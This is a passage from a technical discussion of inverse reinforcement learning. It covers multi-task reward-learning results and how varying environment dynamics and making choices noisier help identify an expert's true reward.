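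Over nine navigation and robot-arm tasks, with five runs each, the method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average. That was 24.7 percentage points higher than the average from picking the best of nine competitors for each task. On block stacking, increasing the number of related tasks from two to four helped, but increasing it to eight did not help further. On lever pulling, adding related tasks made hardly any difference.

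These are strong results for learning from few demonstrations. But Liu and Zhang trained the reward together with the policy in the target environment and did not test the reward on a new agent or under new dynamics, so the results provide no evidence that it is the expert's own reward.

### Which environments to vary

The most useful changes alter the effects of the expert's choices. In the two-state example, lowering the chance of reaching state 0 from 75% to 25% for every action changes the dynamics a great deal, but both environments have exactly the same shaping rewards. For a person tidying a kitchen, blocking the usual route to the bin would reveal more than changing the lighting. Changing where actions lead separates a preference for an action from a preference for its result, and letting the expert stay or turn back shows how much the expert values the states along the way.

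Making some choices harder also helps, because an expert that almost never errs reveals little about the size of its preferences. If each exit at Start led to the wrong place 40% of the time, going left would be only 1.8 better than going right, and an expert at temperature 1 would go right 14% of the time. By the curvature measure, each demonstration would then provide about 40 times as much information about how much better Goal is than Trap.

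A designer with a simulator can check a list of environments before asking an expert for demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compute principal angles directly from the transition tables, and small errors in estimated tables change the sines of the angles at most proportionally. If the learner can't choose environments as it goes, Villin and colleagues suggest choosing them all in advance by calculating what each would reveal about an expert with no preferences.

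The list of environments should include every ability and every kind of state that the target will need, since demonstrations can't show the value of something the expert never had a chance to use or avoid.
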